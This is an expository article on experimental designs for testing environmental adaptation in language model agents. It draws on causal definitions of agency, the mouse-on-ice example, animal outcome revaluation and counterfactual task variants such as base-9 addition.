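# Experimental designs for testing environmental adaptation in language model agents

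## The causal definition of agency and what counts as adaptation

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It becomes a language model agent when software runs it in a loop where it reads a task, writes an action such as a shell command or a game move, and receives the outcome as more text. Experimenters test environmental adaptation by changing something in that loop and comparing the agent's behaviour with and without the change. They may reverse a rule, disable a tool, change the reward for an outcome or assign another goal.

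An agent that completes an ordinary benchmark task may have chosen its steps for their expected effects, or it may have repeated a routine that happened to suit the task. Its score on the unaltered task would be the same in both cases. The difference matters to safety researchers because a system that pursues a goal by flexible means can keep pursuing it in conditions its designers never planned for.

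### Systems moved by reasons

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) provides the causal definition of agency behind these tests. It defines agents as systems that "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different ...". A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses actions based on what it has observed.

The causal definition of agency starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that an agent acts for reasons, choosing an action because it expects a result that it finds desirable. For example, a firm sets the price of its product to maximise profit. If customers became more sensitive to price, and the firm learned of this, it would probably set a different price. A rock may also happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. The firm's price and the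 rock's size are both optimal in their actual circumstances, and can be distinguished only by whether they would change if those circumstances were different.

An earlier formal definition, by Laurent Orseau and others, classed a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described briefly in terms of an objective. Kenton and colleagues raise two problems with this definition. It considers only what the system actually does, so it may count a rock as an agent. It also doesn't help when a system makes a single choice between two options, because no objective can shorten a description that is already minimal. The counterfactual test works even in that case, which makes it useful for the many language model experiments that offer exactly two options.

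Adaptation is a change of policy that fits a change in the consequences of actions or the value of outcomes. A system that responds to a new rule by acting at random has not adapted, because its new behaviour doesn't fit the rule. Adaptation comes in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose in *Agency from a causal perspective* to measure how fast a system adapts and how well it performs afterwards, for instance by its regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. They treat the range of environmental changes a system can handle as its robustness, and the range of changed goals as its retargetability.

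### Mechanisms, outcomes and the timing of an intervention

A structural causal model is a list of variables, each with an equation that computes its value from its causes and random noise. An intervention replaces an equation. The notation do(Y = y) means that the experimenter sets Y to the value y regardless of its usual causes. A "soft" intervention replaces the equation with a different function instead of a constant.

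In the firm example, price, sales and profit are what Kenton and colleagues call object-level variables. They pair each with a mechanism variable that fixes how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for sales is the customers' sensitivity to price, and the mechanism for price is the firm's pricing rule, or policy. Causal modellers commonly assume that mechanisms are independent, so changing one does not change the others. An agent breaks this assumption because its policy responds to the mechanisms of the variables its actions affect. The graph therefore has an arrow from customers' sensitivity to the pricing rule.

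Whether such an arrow can show up in an experiment depends on when the intervention happens. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes interventions made before agents fix their policies from those made after. In its example, a worker decides whether to attend university and an automated system decides whether to hire. If someone forces the worker to attend without the hiring system's knowledge, the hiring rule stays the same, even if it no longer fits. If a lottery replaces the worker's decision and the hiring system learns of this before choosing its rule, it can take the lottery into account. One computes the effect of a pre-policy intervention by altering the game and then solving it, and the effect of a post-policy intervention by solving the original game and then altering the result.

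Pre-policy interventions act on mechanism variables, while post-policy interventions act on object-level variables. Kenton and colleagues explain the difference by imagining a system that meets the same situation many times and can learn only from earlier rounds. A mechanism intervention applies in every round, so the system can learn about it. An object-level intervention affects a single round after learning has settled, so the system can't prepare for it. For example, losing one shipment lowers a firm's sales that day, but an observer can't learn from the loss how the firm sets prices.

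"Awareness" in this account therefore requires only a causal route by which evidence of a change reaches the policy before the system acts, not inner experience. Kenton and colleagues show this with a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. The reward mechanism influences the first reward, which influences the policy for the second choice. Dropping the first round from the graph leaves a direct arrow from the reward mechanism to that policy. In the experiments on language models, a mechanism change is an intervention on how the environment or the reward works that leaves such a route open. In tasks with several participants, the route may be open to only some of them. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) covers this case by letting each agent respond only to the interventions visible to it.

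The statistical test for an arrow is simple to state. Hold every other variable at fixed values r, set the suspected cause W to two different values, and check whether the distribution of V differs:

P(V | do(rest = r, W = w)) ≠ P(V | do(rest = r, W = w′))

This is the logic of a matched control, a run identical to the test run except for the change under study. The inequality alone does not establish that the change in V was sensible. To identify agents from the arrows in a causal graph, Kenton and colleagues assume that agents always play optimally and break ties between equally good policies in a fixed order, so that a policy never changes without a reason. Language models satisfy neither assumption, because they make mistakes and usually sample their outputs at random. Experimenters therefore have to compare frequencies over many runs and check the direction of any shift.

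An experiment will find no arrow, even for an agent, if the intervention leaves the agent's best policy unchanged, if the altered outcome matters too little to affect its behaviour, or if information about the change comes in a form its policy cannot respond to. A failure to adapt is informative only if the experimenter has ruled out these explanations.

A critique on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Discovering agents*, objects that a mechanism is the modeller's invention if nobody can intervene on it and it can be observed only through its object-level variable. The objection has force for firms and animals, but less for tasks that run in software, where an experimenter can rewrite the rule that links an action to its result. The policy is harder to determine, because one can only estimate it from samples of behaviour, and an exact measurement would take infinitely many.

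### Separating ends from means

A firm responds to changes in how customers buy and to changes in how sales turn into profit, yet it may care only about the profit. Kenton and colleagues separate the two with a label on the arrows between mechanisms. An arrow from the mechanism of an outcome W to the policy for an action V is "terminal" if it passes a pair of tests:

- The policy still responds to changes in W's mechanism after the experimenter has cut W off from everything downstream of it.
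- The policy stops responding to those changes once the experimenter has cut the action V off from everything downstream of it.

The cuts must also be mechanism interventions, so that the agent can learn of them too. Suppose the state pays the firm a flat sum whatever it sells. Sales then no longer affect profit, so a firm that valued sales only as a means to profit would stop adjusting its price to its customers. If the managers valued market share for its own sake, the firm would keep adjusting. Now suppose instead that the price has no effect on anything. Changes in the profit formula should then not change the pricing rule, because no price would serve the firm better than another. If the rule still changed, something other than the consequences of the price would be causing it to change.

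An algorithm then labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility, something the agent values in itself, if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Kenton and colleagues apply the whole procedure to an example in which a mouse looks for cheese on slippery ice.

The labels depend on which variables the model includes. If the modeller leaves profit out of the graph, the algorithm will label sales as the utility. Similarly, an experiment that records a game's score but none of the score's effects can show that an agent adapts to what produces score, but not whether score is the agent's utility or a means to something else.

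### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose an engineer alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so it is not an agent under the causal definition. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process does qualify as an agent.

Kenton and colleagues apply the same argument to reinforcement learning, in which a training procedure adjusts a system to earn more reward. Retraining in a changed environment would produce a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent. The finished policy "in general" does not, because it stays fixed after training even if its actions come to have different effects. They regard this as an insight into simple agents, which get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

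The argument obviously threatens any claim that a language model is an agent, since its weights normally stay fixed while people use it. How serious the threat is depends on what counts as the policy. When zac_kenton (2022) summarised *Discovering Agents* on the AI Alignment Forum, Ryan Carey, who co-wrote the work on causal games, replied that the definition can be applied only once the policy has been identified, and that physical systems do not come with one already identified. It is unclear, for example, whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Carey added that an action's effects cannot reach back and influence the action, so a policy can respond only to some representation of those effects, and he doubted that there is an objective answer to what counts as such a representation. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the definition, answered that a spinal reflex inherits its agency from evolution,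 as the thermostat does from its designers. He distinguished such cases from "proper agents", which adapt by themselves, and admitted that his thoughts on this were half-developed.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue further, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, that whether a system adapts depends on which changes in behaviour an observer counts, just as its boundary depends on where the observer draws it. Given a policy that maps each input to an action, one observer may count any change of output as adaptation, while another may call the policy fixed because the same input always gets the same action. Abel and colleagues hold that neither is mistaken. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then no longer be an objective feature of a system. The dispute is less of a problem for experiments,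 because once an experimenter has specified the policy and the environment, whether one depends on the other is a matter of fact, even if people still disagree about what to call an agent.

A workable choice for language models follows from a later definition. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) treats an agent as a map from interventions to policies. Such a map can stay fixed while the policies that come out of it differ. Write f for the function that the network computes, c for the text it has received so far, o for the latest observation and a for an action. The policy in force at that moment is

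π_c(a | o) = f(a | c, o)

Training has fixed f. If c changes to c′ because the text now contains information about a different rule, the policy becomes π_c′, which may or may not suit the new rule. A change announced in the prompt alters c directly. An unannounced change affects c only through feedback, as the results of the agent's actions accumulate during the episode (one run of the task from start to finish).

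This redescription does not change how we classify the thermostat. Its temperature reading reflects the altered heater, since the room gets colder, but its rule does not use that information. A thermostat with an extra switch marked "heater reversed" is a harder case because it would pass a test consisting of only that change, so the range of changes matters. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent able to keep its regret within a bound across a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process behind its data. Responding well to one or two altered rules falls far short of that theorem's premise.

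### In-context learning as the candidate

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by the text in its prompt, while its weights stay fixed. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) under the "few-shot" form of in-context learning, in which a user puts a few worked examples into the prompt and the model handles a new case in the same way.

Research on meta-learning, or learning to learn, explains how a fixed function could adapt. The training procedure draws a task at random, clears the network's memory, shows it a sequence from that task, adjusts the weights to improve its predictions, and repeats with another task. Since no single answer suits every task, the network does best by inferring the task from the sequence. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) attributes the resulting adaptation to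 the dynamics of the network's memory.

A small calculation shows what the ideal looks like. Suppose that half the training sequences come from a source that emits A nine times in ten, and half from a source that emits B nine times in ten. The best predictor weights each source by its probability given the sequence x so far:

P(next is A | x) = Σ_s P(A | s) · P(s | x)

The formula initially gives A a probability of 0.5. This rises to about 0.89 after two As, then falls to 0.18 if three Bs follow. The prediction switches from favouring A to favouring B even though the formula stays the same.

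Trained networks can come close to this ideal. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared meta-trained networks with Bayes-optimal agents on prediction and bandit tasks, and found that they behaved alike and had a similar computational structure. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) considers a source that switches partway through a sequence, so the ideal predictor must also weigh hypotheses about when the switch happened. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes the learned procedure as running only through the network's activations, without updating the weights.

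So the claim that a frozen policy cannot adapt has exceptions, which Kenton and colleagues allow for by saying "in general". This evidence applies less directly to language models. These networks trained on families of tasks that the researchers had specified, whereas a language model learns from a huge, uncontrolled mixture of text for which nobody can write down the ideal predictor. Meta-learning shows that adaptation with fixed weights is possible, but whether a given language model adapts on a given task has to be tested.

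Published opinions on that point differ. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build on the causal definition. What they call functional agency requires generating actions towards an objective, representing how actions relate to outcomes, and adjusting behaviour when that relation changes. They hold that language models meet the third requirement in its weakest form, by adapting through context, but for the second have no more than correlations between prompts and responses. MacDermott and colleagues rate language models more highly, placing them on the highest of Dennett's four levels of agent, those that learn from others, partly because a prompt can teach them things. Neither group bases its assessment on an experiment that altered the consequences of a model's actions.

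### Pattern completion and its three forms

The main alternative to adaptation as an explanation for a correct output is pattern completion, in which the model produces a likely continuation of the text, from training data or context, without using the changed consequences of actions. A language model always predicts text in some sense, but this is compatible with adaptation, since the best way to predict what a competent player would do under a new rule may be to work out what the rule implies.

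A text game might have a red lever that opens a gate and a blue lever that floods the room. The agent reads in the prompt that someone has swapped the wiring, and it pulls the blue lever. It could have arrived at that choice in at least three ways.

A model can appear to adapt when it is only recalling a familiar solution. Puzzles with swapped levers may be common enough in the training text that the model has memorized the answers to both the original and the altered version. Recall can also make the model fail, as when it pulls the red lever because red is right in the version it has seen most often. An experimenter can make recall a less likely explanation for success by using rules that are unlikely to appear in any existing puzzle, and by varying them so that no single memorized answer fits every version.

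A model that imitates its context copies actions from the record in the prompt. If that record shows earlier attempts in which someone pulled the blue lever, a model that copies the most frequent or most recent action will pull blue too, regardless of the results. Imitation and adaptation lead to different choices only when the most common action in the record is not the one that was rewarded.

A model that obeys a cue is responding to the prompt's wording rather than to what the levers do. Phrases such as "has swapped" or "note that" suggest that the usual answer is now wrong, and with only two levers, that is enough for the model to pick the other one. If the prompt says which lever to pull, instead of only what has changed, the model just has to comply. The second test for a terminal arrow suggests a control. The prompt keeps the sentence about the wiring but states that the gate is now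 open and the water is off, so neither lever does anything. If the model's preference still flips from red to blue, the flip does not depend on consequences. Announcing that two lamps elsewhere in the room have been swapped would serve much the same purpose.

Announced and unannounced changes leave a test's results open to different rival explanations. An announcement may cue the model to recall a response from training. Without an announcement, the context fills with the agent's own failed attempts, which an imitating model would repeat. The border between recall and adaptation is also not sharp. A model may have learned a general schema for swapped controls from its training text, and if it can apply that schema to levers, pipes and menu buttons alike, "recall" becomes a less useful description of the result.

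### Network and character

A positive result also raises the question of whether to attribute the adaptation to the network or the character. The network is the trained model with its fixed weights. The character is the persona whose words and actions the network produces under a given prompt, such as a careful assistant or a thief in a story. MacDermott and colleagues include such characters, which they call "LLM simulacra", in their list of agents, along with bacteria, football teams and governments. If a character told of a new rule changes its plan, the adaptation may belong to the character alone, just as a character in a novel can change plans without the novelist having any stake in the outcome. It may equally reflect something the network does under every persona. The prompt both reports the change and sets up the character, so editing it may produce a different character instead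 of the same one with a new policy. Researchers dispute whether swapping the character while keeping the change can distinguish these possibilities.

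## A worked design with a mouse, ice and cheese

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the causal definition with a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches its chosen side with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Finding the cheese is worth 1, and missing it 0.

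The example is easy to turn into a test for a language model. An experimenter describes the squares in a prompt, asks the model to choose one, and then changes p or q. This experiment is hypothetical, and its figures are calculations of what different kinds of system would do. They are worth making before a real experiment because they show which systems the design can distinguish.

### The choice in numbers

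The mouse finds the cheese either by arriving where it meant to go or by slipping towards it:

P(cheese | go right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

P(cheese | go left) = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30

Going right is therefore better by 0.40. In general, the advantage of going right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Changing p to 0.25, so that the ice usually carries the mouse away from the side it chose, reverses the sign of the first factor. Changing q to 0.1 reverses the sign of the second. Either change alone makes left the better choice, with the same 0.70 chance of cheese. With both changes, the signs cancel and the mouse should go right again, because the ice will usually carry it left, where the cheese usually is.

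The word "right" in the prompt could favour one answer before the model takes the ice into account, because it also means "correct". *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that informative action labels made language models explore less, which helped when the labels matched the rewards and severely hurt performance when they did not. The experimenter should therefore name the two directions with arbitrary letters and swap the letters between runs. The same paper found that negative rewards led to much more exploration than equivalent positive ones, so the scoring should stay at 1 and 0 in every condition.

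Deciding the correct answers in advance also helps. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026), a model replies with one of six actions. The scorer determines the expected action before the model answers and keeps it out of the prompt. The study measures whether the reply changes as expected when the decisive fact changes, and stays the same when only an irrelevant cue changes.

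### Reversing one rule, then both

Four prompts are enough to distinguish several kinds of system. Each prompt states the original rules, then any changes to them, and asks for a single choice.

| System | No change | Ice reversed | Cheese moved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the consequences | right | left | left | right |
| Switches at any mention of a change | right | left | left | left |
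| Attends only to where the cheese is | right | right | left | left |
| Repeats the usual choice | right | right | right | right |

A system that switches its answer whenever the prompt mentions a change gets both single reversals right, so an experimenter who tested only those would conclude that it adapts. It fails the double reversal, where the prompt mentions the most change but the correct answer is the original one. A system that attends only to the cheese passes if the experimenter moves only the cheese. It fails when the ice reverses, and again under the double reversal, where it heads straight for the cheese and usually slips away from it.

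A system can pass all four prompts by following a crude rule of switching direction once for each change mentioned. After two changes it is back to choosing right, without having used what the changes mean. Changes that alter the numbers but not the best choice will detect this. If p falls only from 0.75 to 0.60, going right still finds the cheese with probability 0.58, so a system that works out the consequences will still choose right, while one that counts changes will switch.

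Setting p or q to 0.5 gives a further control, corresponding to the cuts in the test for a terminal arrow. When p is 0.5, the mouse's choice doesn't affect where it ends up, so moving the cheese gives it no reason to choose differently. A model that still picks the side with the cheese is following an association between cheese and direction. When q is 0.5, both ends are equally good, so reversing the ice should make no difference. Kenton and colleagues use this case to show that the mouse values its position only as a means to cheese. A language model may well favour one letter when the options are equal, but that preference should be the same before and after the change.

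*Discovering Agents* is public and describes how the mouse's behaviour changes when q goes from 0.9 to 0.1, so a model may recall the answer. To guard against this, the experimenter should vary the probabilities and the setting. A model might also treat the prompts as exercises in multiplying probabilities. This still counts as adaptation, but it is weak evidence about what the model would do if it had to discover the change for itself.

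### When nobody announces the change

Suppose instead that the mouse plays repeatedly. It knows that one direction leads to the cheese 70% of the time and the other 30%, but not which is which. After each trial, it learns only whether it got the cheese. Going right is better for the first 20 trials, and then the ice or the cheese reverses without notice.

A system that copies the most frequent action in its record will never switch, because it has mostly gone right and every further move to the right adds to that majority. Real models show a similar tendency, which *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls frequency bias. The paper measures it by constructing histories of 2 to 10 steps and checking whether the model repeats the most frequent action even though the history contains a better one. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning reduced the bias in a 2-billion-parameter model but did not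 remove it.

Win-stay, lose-shift is almost as simple. The mouse repeats an action that just found cheese and switches after one that did not. Before the reversal, a mouse that went right succeeds and stays with probability 0.7, and a mouse that went left fails and switches to the right with probability 0.7. Either way, it goes right on the next trial 70% of the time. After the reversal, this falls to 30%, and the shift is complete after one trial under the new conditions. The rule has no model of the world and uses only the result of the last trial. The mouse's behaviour shifts to suit the new conditions, so it adapts in a shallow sense, but it finds the cheese only 58% of the time, compared with 70% for a mouse that always takes the better direction.

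An ideal learner, which weighs all its evidence by probability theory, can be much slower. Let L be its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that right is better divided by the probability that left is. Each outcome moves L by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 in one direction or the other. While right is better, the expected movement per trial is

0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.85 ≈ 0.34 nats

where a nat is the unit of evidence for natural logarithms. After 20 trials L averages about 6.8, which is odds of nearly 900 to 1 in favour of right. If the learner assumes that the world never changes, the new evidence has to cancel the old at the same 0.34 nats per trial, so it needs about 20 further trials before it switches.

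A learner that expects changes can't become so confident. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived the best way to update beliefs when the better option may switch at any step with a fixed probability H:

L_n = ψ(L_{n−1}, H) + LLR_n

Here LLR_n is the new evidence, and ψ is the old belief adjusted for the possibility that the world has just changed. When H = 0, there is no adjustment and evidence adds up, as it does for the fixed-world learner. When H = 0.5, past evidence has no effect. In between, ψ cannot exceed ln((1 − H)/H), because however strongly the past favours right, there is still a chance H that the switch has happened since. For a learner that expects a change every 20 trials, H is 1/20 and the limit is ln 19 ≈ 2.94. At 0.34 nats per trial, average evidence brings the log-odds from that limit down to zero in at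 most about nine trials. The learner is usually below the limit, and its confidence also decays between trials. If every outcome carried exactly the average evidence, it would switch after about five trials.

Slow switching alone is therefore not evidence against agency. Ten trials after the reversal, the fixed-world learner is still going right. It has used every outcome correctly, and its only error is assuming a stable world, but its behavior looks like perseveration (continuing an action after feedback has shown that it no longer works). By then, the win-stay, lose-shift rule has overtaken both learners without representing ice or cheese.

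Varying the length of the stable period gives a better diagnosis than a single measure of speed. If the reversal comes after 40 trials instead of 20, the fixed-world learner's delay doubles, while the learner that expects changes still needs at most nine trials and win-stay, lose-shift still needs one. The experimenter can also tell the system in one group of runs that changes are common, and in another that they are rare. Only a system that uses this information will switch at different speeds in the two groups. People adjust to the rate of change, though imperfectly. Glaze and colleagues had volunteers judge which of two sources had produced each point on a screen. The source switched at a different rate in each block of trials. Nobody told the volunteers these rates, but the rates that best explained their choices correlated with the true ones at 0.72.

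The right baseline also depends on how informative the feedback is. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) gave language models a set of psychology experiments, one of which used two slot machines, one paying about 60 dollars a turn and the other about 40. According to the prompt, the better machine would change every 18 to 22 turns. If the stated payout spread of 8 is a standard deviation, as the sample payouts suggest, one turn provides about 3.1 nats of evidence, which is nine times as much as one of the mouse's trials and more than the ln 19 limit. An ideal learner would usually notice a switch within a turn or two, so a nine-turn delay would be a failure in this task, even though it is compatible with ideal learning in the mouse's.

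### What an announcement adds

If the game prints a notice after trial 20 that the ice has reversed, a system that plans goes left on trial 21. It doesn't need the exact values of p and q. It only needs to know that right used to work and that the ice now carries it the other way. The majority copier goes right. Win-stay, lose-shift still responds to the outcome of trial 20, from before the reversal, so it goes right 70% of the time. Both learners also go right if they can use only outcomes as evidence.

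The first choice after the notice separates planning from rules driven by feedback, because the agent has not yet had any feedback since the notice. By trial 30 the two will be harder to tell apart, because agents that rely on feedback will have begun to learn from outcomes. The experimenter should either score only the first choice or stop reporting outcomes after the notice.

When the change is announced, the system that switches at any mention of change becomes a problem again, because it would also go left on trial 21. The design therefore needs both the single and double reversals. The double reversal exposes this system, which relies on the cue, but would not expose the feedback-driven rules, because they mostly go right and right is correct in that condition. The single reversal exposes those rules.

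### Outcome revaluation in animals

Psychologists faced the same problem with rats. A rat trained to press a lever for food may press to get the food or out of habit. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) reviews outcome revaluation, the method used to distinguish the two, and cites experiments by Adams and Dickinson from 1981 among its sources. After training the rat, the experimenter makes the food less desirable, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and then tests whether it still presses when the lever delivers nothing. A goal-directed rat should press less because it no longer wants the food. A habitual rat should keep pressing because its habit has not changed. Rats tend to be goal-directed after moderate training and habitual after extensive training.

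Withholding food during the test, like scoring only trial 21, prevents the subject from learning which choice is better from the test itself. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, experimenters reduced the value of one of two foods that rats had earned with separate levers. Neither lever delivered anything for the first five minutes of the test, but during that time the rats still pressed less on the lever for the devalued food.

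Animals can also fail to change an action when they no longer want its result. *Reward-Related Behavioral Paradigms for Addiction Research in the Mouse* reports on mice that had learned to press a lever for pellets. After the experimenters paired the pellets with lithium chloride, which causes illness, the mice ate significantly fewer of them but pressed the lever as often as untreated mice. Few people would conclude that these mice are not agents, so a language model shouldn't be ruled out as an agent just because it fails one such test.

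*Navigation through the complex world* (2023) gives a criterion for goal-directed behaviour in animals that covers the same two kinds of change as adaptation, in the consequences of actions and in the value of outcomes. Spoiling the cheese would not quite work for the prompt experiment, because the mouse would then have no reason to go either way. The design needs two foods, with cheese usually on the right and nuts on the left, so that if one food loses its value, the other becomes the better goal.

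Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a version of the devaluation experiment for language model agents. One copy of an agent trains briefly on earning rewards and an identical copy trains at length. The experimenter then devalues an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing the change or by telling the agent that it is now worthless, and tests both copies without feedback. Schulz and Scheuber warn that the training text already describes how habits form and persist, so an agent could show the expected pattern by extrapolating from that text. They suggest checking for this by asking models from other developers to predict the result from a description of the experiment. If those models predict it correctly, the behaviour doesn't show whether the agent formed a habit or extrapolated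 from the text. This check would be of little use for the mouse prompts, because any model able to do the arithmetic would predict the correct choice, whether or not the tested model had reasoned its way to it.

### Changed rewards and changed transitions

A system can respond properly to a devalued outcome without a full model of its environment. For example, it can use a successor representation, which stores how often each situation tends to follow from each starting point but not the individual steps between them. The system combines these frequencies with current rewards to calculate the value of each starting point. Carvalho and colleagues explain that such a system adapts quickly when rewards change but not when the routes to them change.

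Momennejad and colleagues tested people for this pattern in 2017. Participants first learned two sequences. One began at state 1 and ended in 10 dollars, and the other began at state 2 and ended in 1 dollar. They then relearned only the later part of each sequence. In reward revaluation, the two final payments swapped places. In transition revaluation, the payments stayed where they were, but the middle states now led to the opposite endings. In both cases, state 2 became the better place to start. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* points out that participants did not revisit the starting states before choosing between them, so they could not have learned the answer from direct experience.

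A learner that only stores the value of each starting point would still choose state 1 in both conditions, while one that plans with a model of the steps would choose state 2 in both. A learner with a successor representation would choose state 2 after the rewards changed but state 1 after the transitions changed. People adapted to both changes but did significantly better when the rewards changed, which suggests that they combine planning with a successor representation.

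Moving the cheese is a reward revaluation, because it changes which end has the reward, and reversing the ice is a transition revaluation. A mouse with a successor representation that was told of both changes but had not walked on the new ice would respond only to the cheese and go left under the double reversal. The system in the table that attends only to the cheese is therefore a plausible kind of learner. A language model needs this shortcut less when the whole record is still in its prompt, so a failure limited to the ice might have another cause, such as difficulty combining the two rules.

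### The two-step task

The two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, tests for planning without announcing a change. CogBench gave it to language models as a story about space travel. On each of 20 days, the model boards a spaceship to planet X or planet Y, and the ship reaches the intended planet 70% of the time. On the planet where it lands, the model trades with one of two aliens and receives treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts over time.

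The informative days are those when the ship lands in the wrong place. Suppose the model boards the ship for Y, lands on X and finds treasure there. If it simply repeats rewarded actions, it will board the ship for Y again, but if it plans, it will switch to the ship for X, which is more likely to take it back to the treasure. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) identifies this switch after a rewarded rare transition as the characteristic behaviour of model-based strategies. The mouse could face the same choice if the game showed it where it landed. After aiming right, slipping left and finding cheese, it would have to choose whether to aim right again.

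Coda-Forno and colleagues measured planning with a regression that predicted whether the model would repeat its first choice. The predictors were whether the last trip had found treasure, whether the ship had gone to its usual destination, and the interaction of the two. Only the interaction indicates planning. Total treasure can't be used to measure it because the task gives the same average reward with or without planning. The proprietary models that could solve the task scored at least as high as people on this measure, and GPT-4 scored well above them. Across five models, asking for the underlying principles before an answer more than doubled the score. The models date from 2023, so the study is now mainly of interest for its method.

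The mouse example shows a weakness in the prompt, which is that each ship is named after the planet it usually reaches. A model could choose a ship by looking for the planet named next to the last treasure, or by avoiding the one named next to the last junk. This name matching would produce the same interaction as planning without using the 70% transition probability. Reversing the transitions and telling the model would separate the two strategies. If the ship for X now lands on Y 70% of the time, a model that plans will board the ship for Y to reach X, while a model that matches names will board the ship for X.

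## Familiar tasks with one rule altered in the prompt

An experimenter can state a changed rule in the prompt for almost any task whose usual rules are well known, such as addition or chess. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with eleven tasks, testing whether GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 had learned general skills or only the version of each task most common in their training text. Those models are now several generations old and their scores are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still reuse the design and disagree about what a drop in score means.

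### Eleven tasks, each with one assumption changed

Wu and colleagues write a task as a function f_w, which maps an input to the correct output under a set of assumptions w. For addition, w includes the number base. They call a version with unusual assumptions counterfactual. The same general procedure solves both the default and counterfactual versions, but the correct answers differ. They claim only that counterfactual versions are rarer in training text than the default, not that they never appear there.

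The addition task used base 8, 9, 11 or 16 instead of base 10. Two programming tasks, predicting a program's output and writing a program, used "ThonPy", an invented language identical to Python except that it counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. In the chess task, knights and bishops traded starting squares and the model judged whether an opening was legal. In the card game SET, one of the four matching rules was reversed. The other six tasks involved sentences in unusual word orders, logic puzzles with false premises, rooms with swapped or rotated compass directions, upside-down drawings, retuned guitars and ukuleles, and melodies in unfamiliar keys.

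In one addition prompt, Wu and colleagues ask the model for 59 + 37 in base 11. Nine plus seven is one eleven and five, so the last digit is 5 and 1 carries over, which makes the answer 95. In base 10 it would be 96. They drew 1,000 sums for each base and made sure that every sum outside base 10 had a different answer in base 10. A model that adds in base 10 anyway therefore scores zero. Both versions of the prompt tell the model that it is a mathematician, so a change of role can't explain a difference in scores.

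A model might answer wrongly only because it did not understand the altered rule. To detect this, Wu and colleagues gave each task a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer also depends on the rule. In arithmetic, the model must give the number that follows a given one, such as 120 after 11A in base 11. Half of the 200 test numbers end in the highest digit of the base and require a carry, while the other half end in 0 and do not, so a model can't pass by always carrying. In chess, the model must say where the knights and bishops start.

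The check cannot fully separate understanding a rule from applying it, because the model has to apply the rule to answer. In ThonPy, the model has to say what `"qrstu"[4]` prints, which is "t" instead of Python's "u". Passing shows that the rule can change the model's answer to an easy question, but a longer problem requires the model to keep applying the rule through many steps.

### How far the scores fell

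GPT-4 was generally the strongest of the models. The table gives its accuracy when the prompt told it to think step by step.

| Task and altered rule | Usual rule | Altered rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Program output, positions counted from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Legality of chess openings, knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
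| Finding the third card in SET, one rule inverted | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Logic puzzles, premises contrary to common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Placing objects in a room, directions rotated by 180° | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |

The rotation produced the largest fall. Swapping only north and south left GPT-4 at 71%, possibly because some plotting libraries also flip the vertical axis.

In chess, half of the 400 openings were legal only in the usual set-up and half only in the swapped one. GPT-4 named the new starting squares correctly every time but showed almost no ability to apply the altered rule. Its score of 53.6% is within sampling error of the 50% expected from guessing.

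GPT-4 adapted to base 9 better than the drop in its score suggests. A model that ignored the rule and kept adding in base 10 would have scored zero, so GPT-4 must have used base 9 correctly in more than a third of the sums. Wu and colleagues measure how general its skill at addition is by comparing its base 9 score with its base 10 score. A test of whether it adapted at all would compare its base 9 score with zero.

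### Memorised procedures or harder tasks

Inferring memorisation from the drop depends mainly on the assumption that the usual and altered versions are equally hard. If they are, a model with a general procedure should do equally well on both, and a lower score on the altered version means that its procedure depends on the usual conditions. Wu and colleagues admit that they cannot guarantee equal difficulty. Base 11 has an extra digit to reason about, and sums in base 9 are longer on average. A musician asked for a note of a melody in an unusual key may recall the familiar version and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one.

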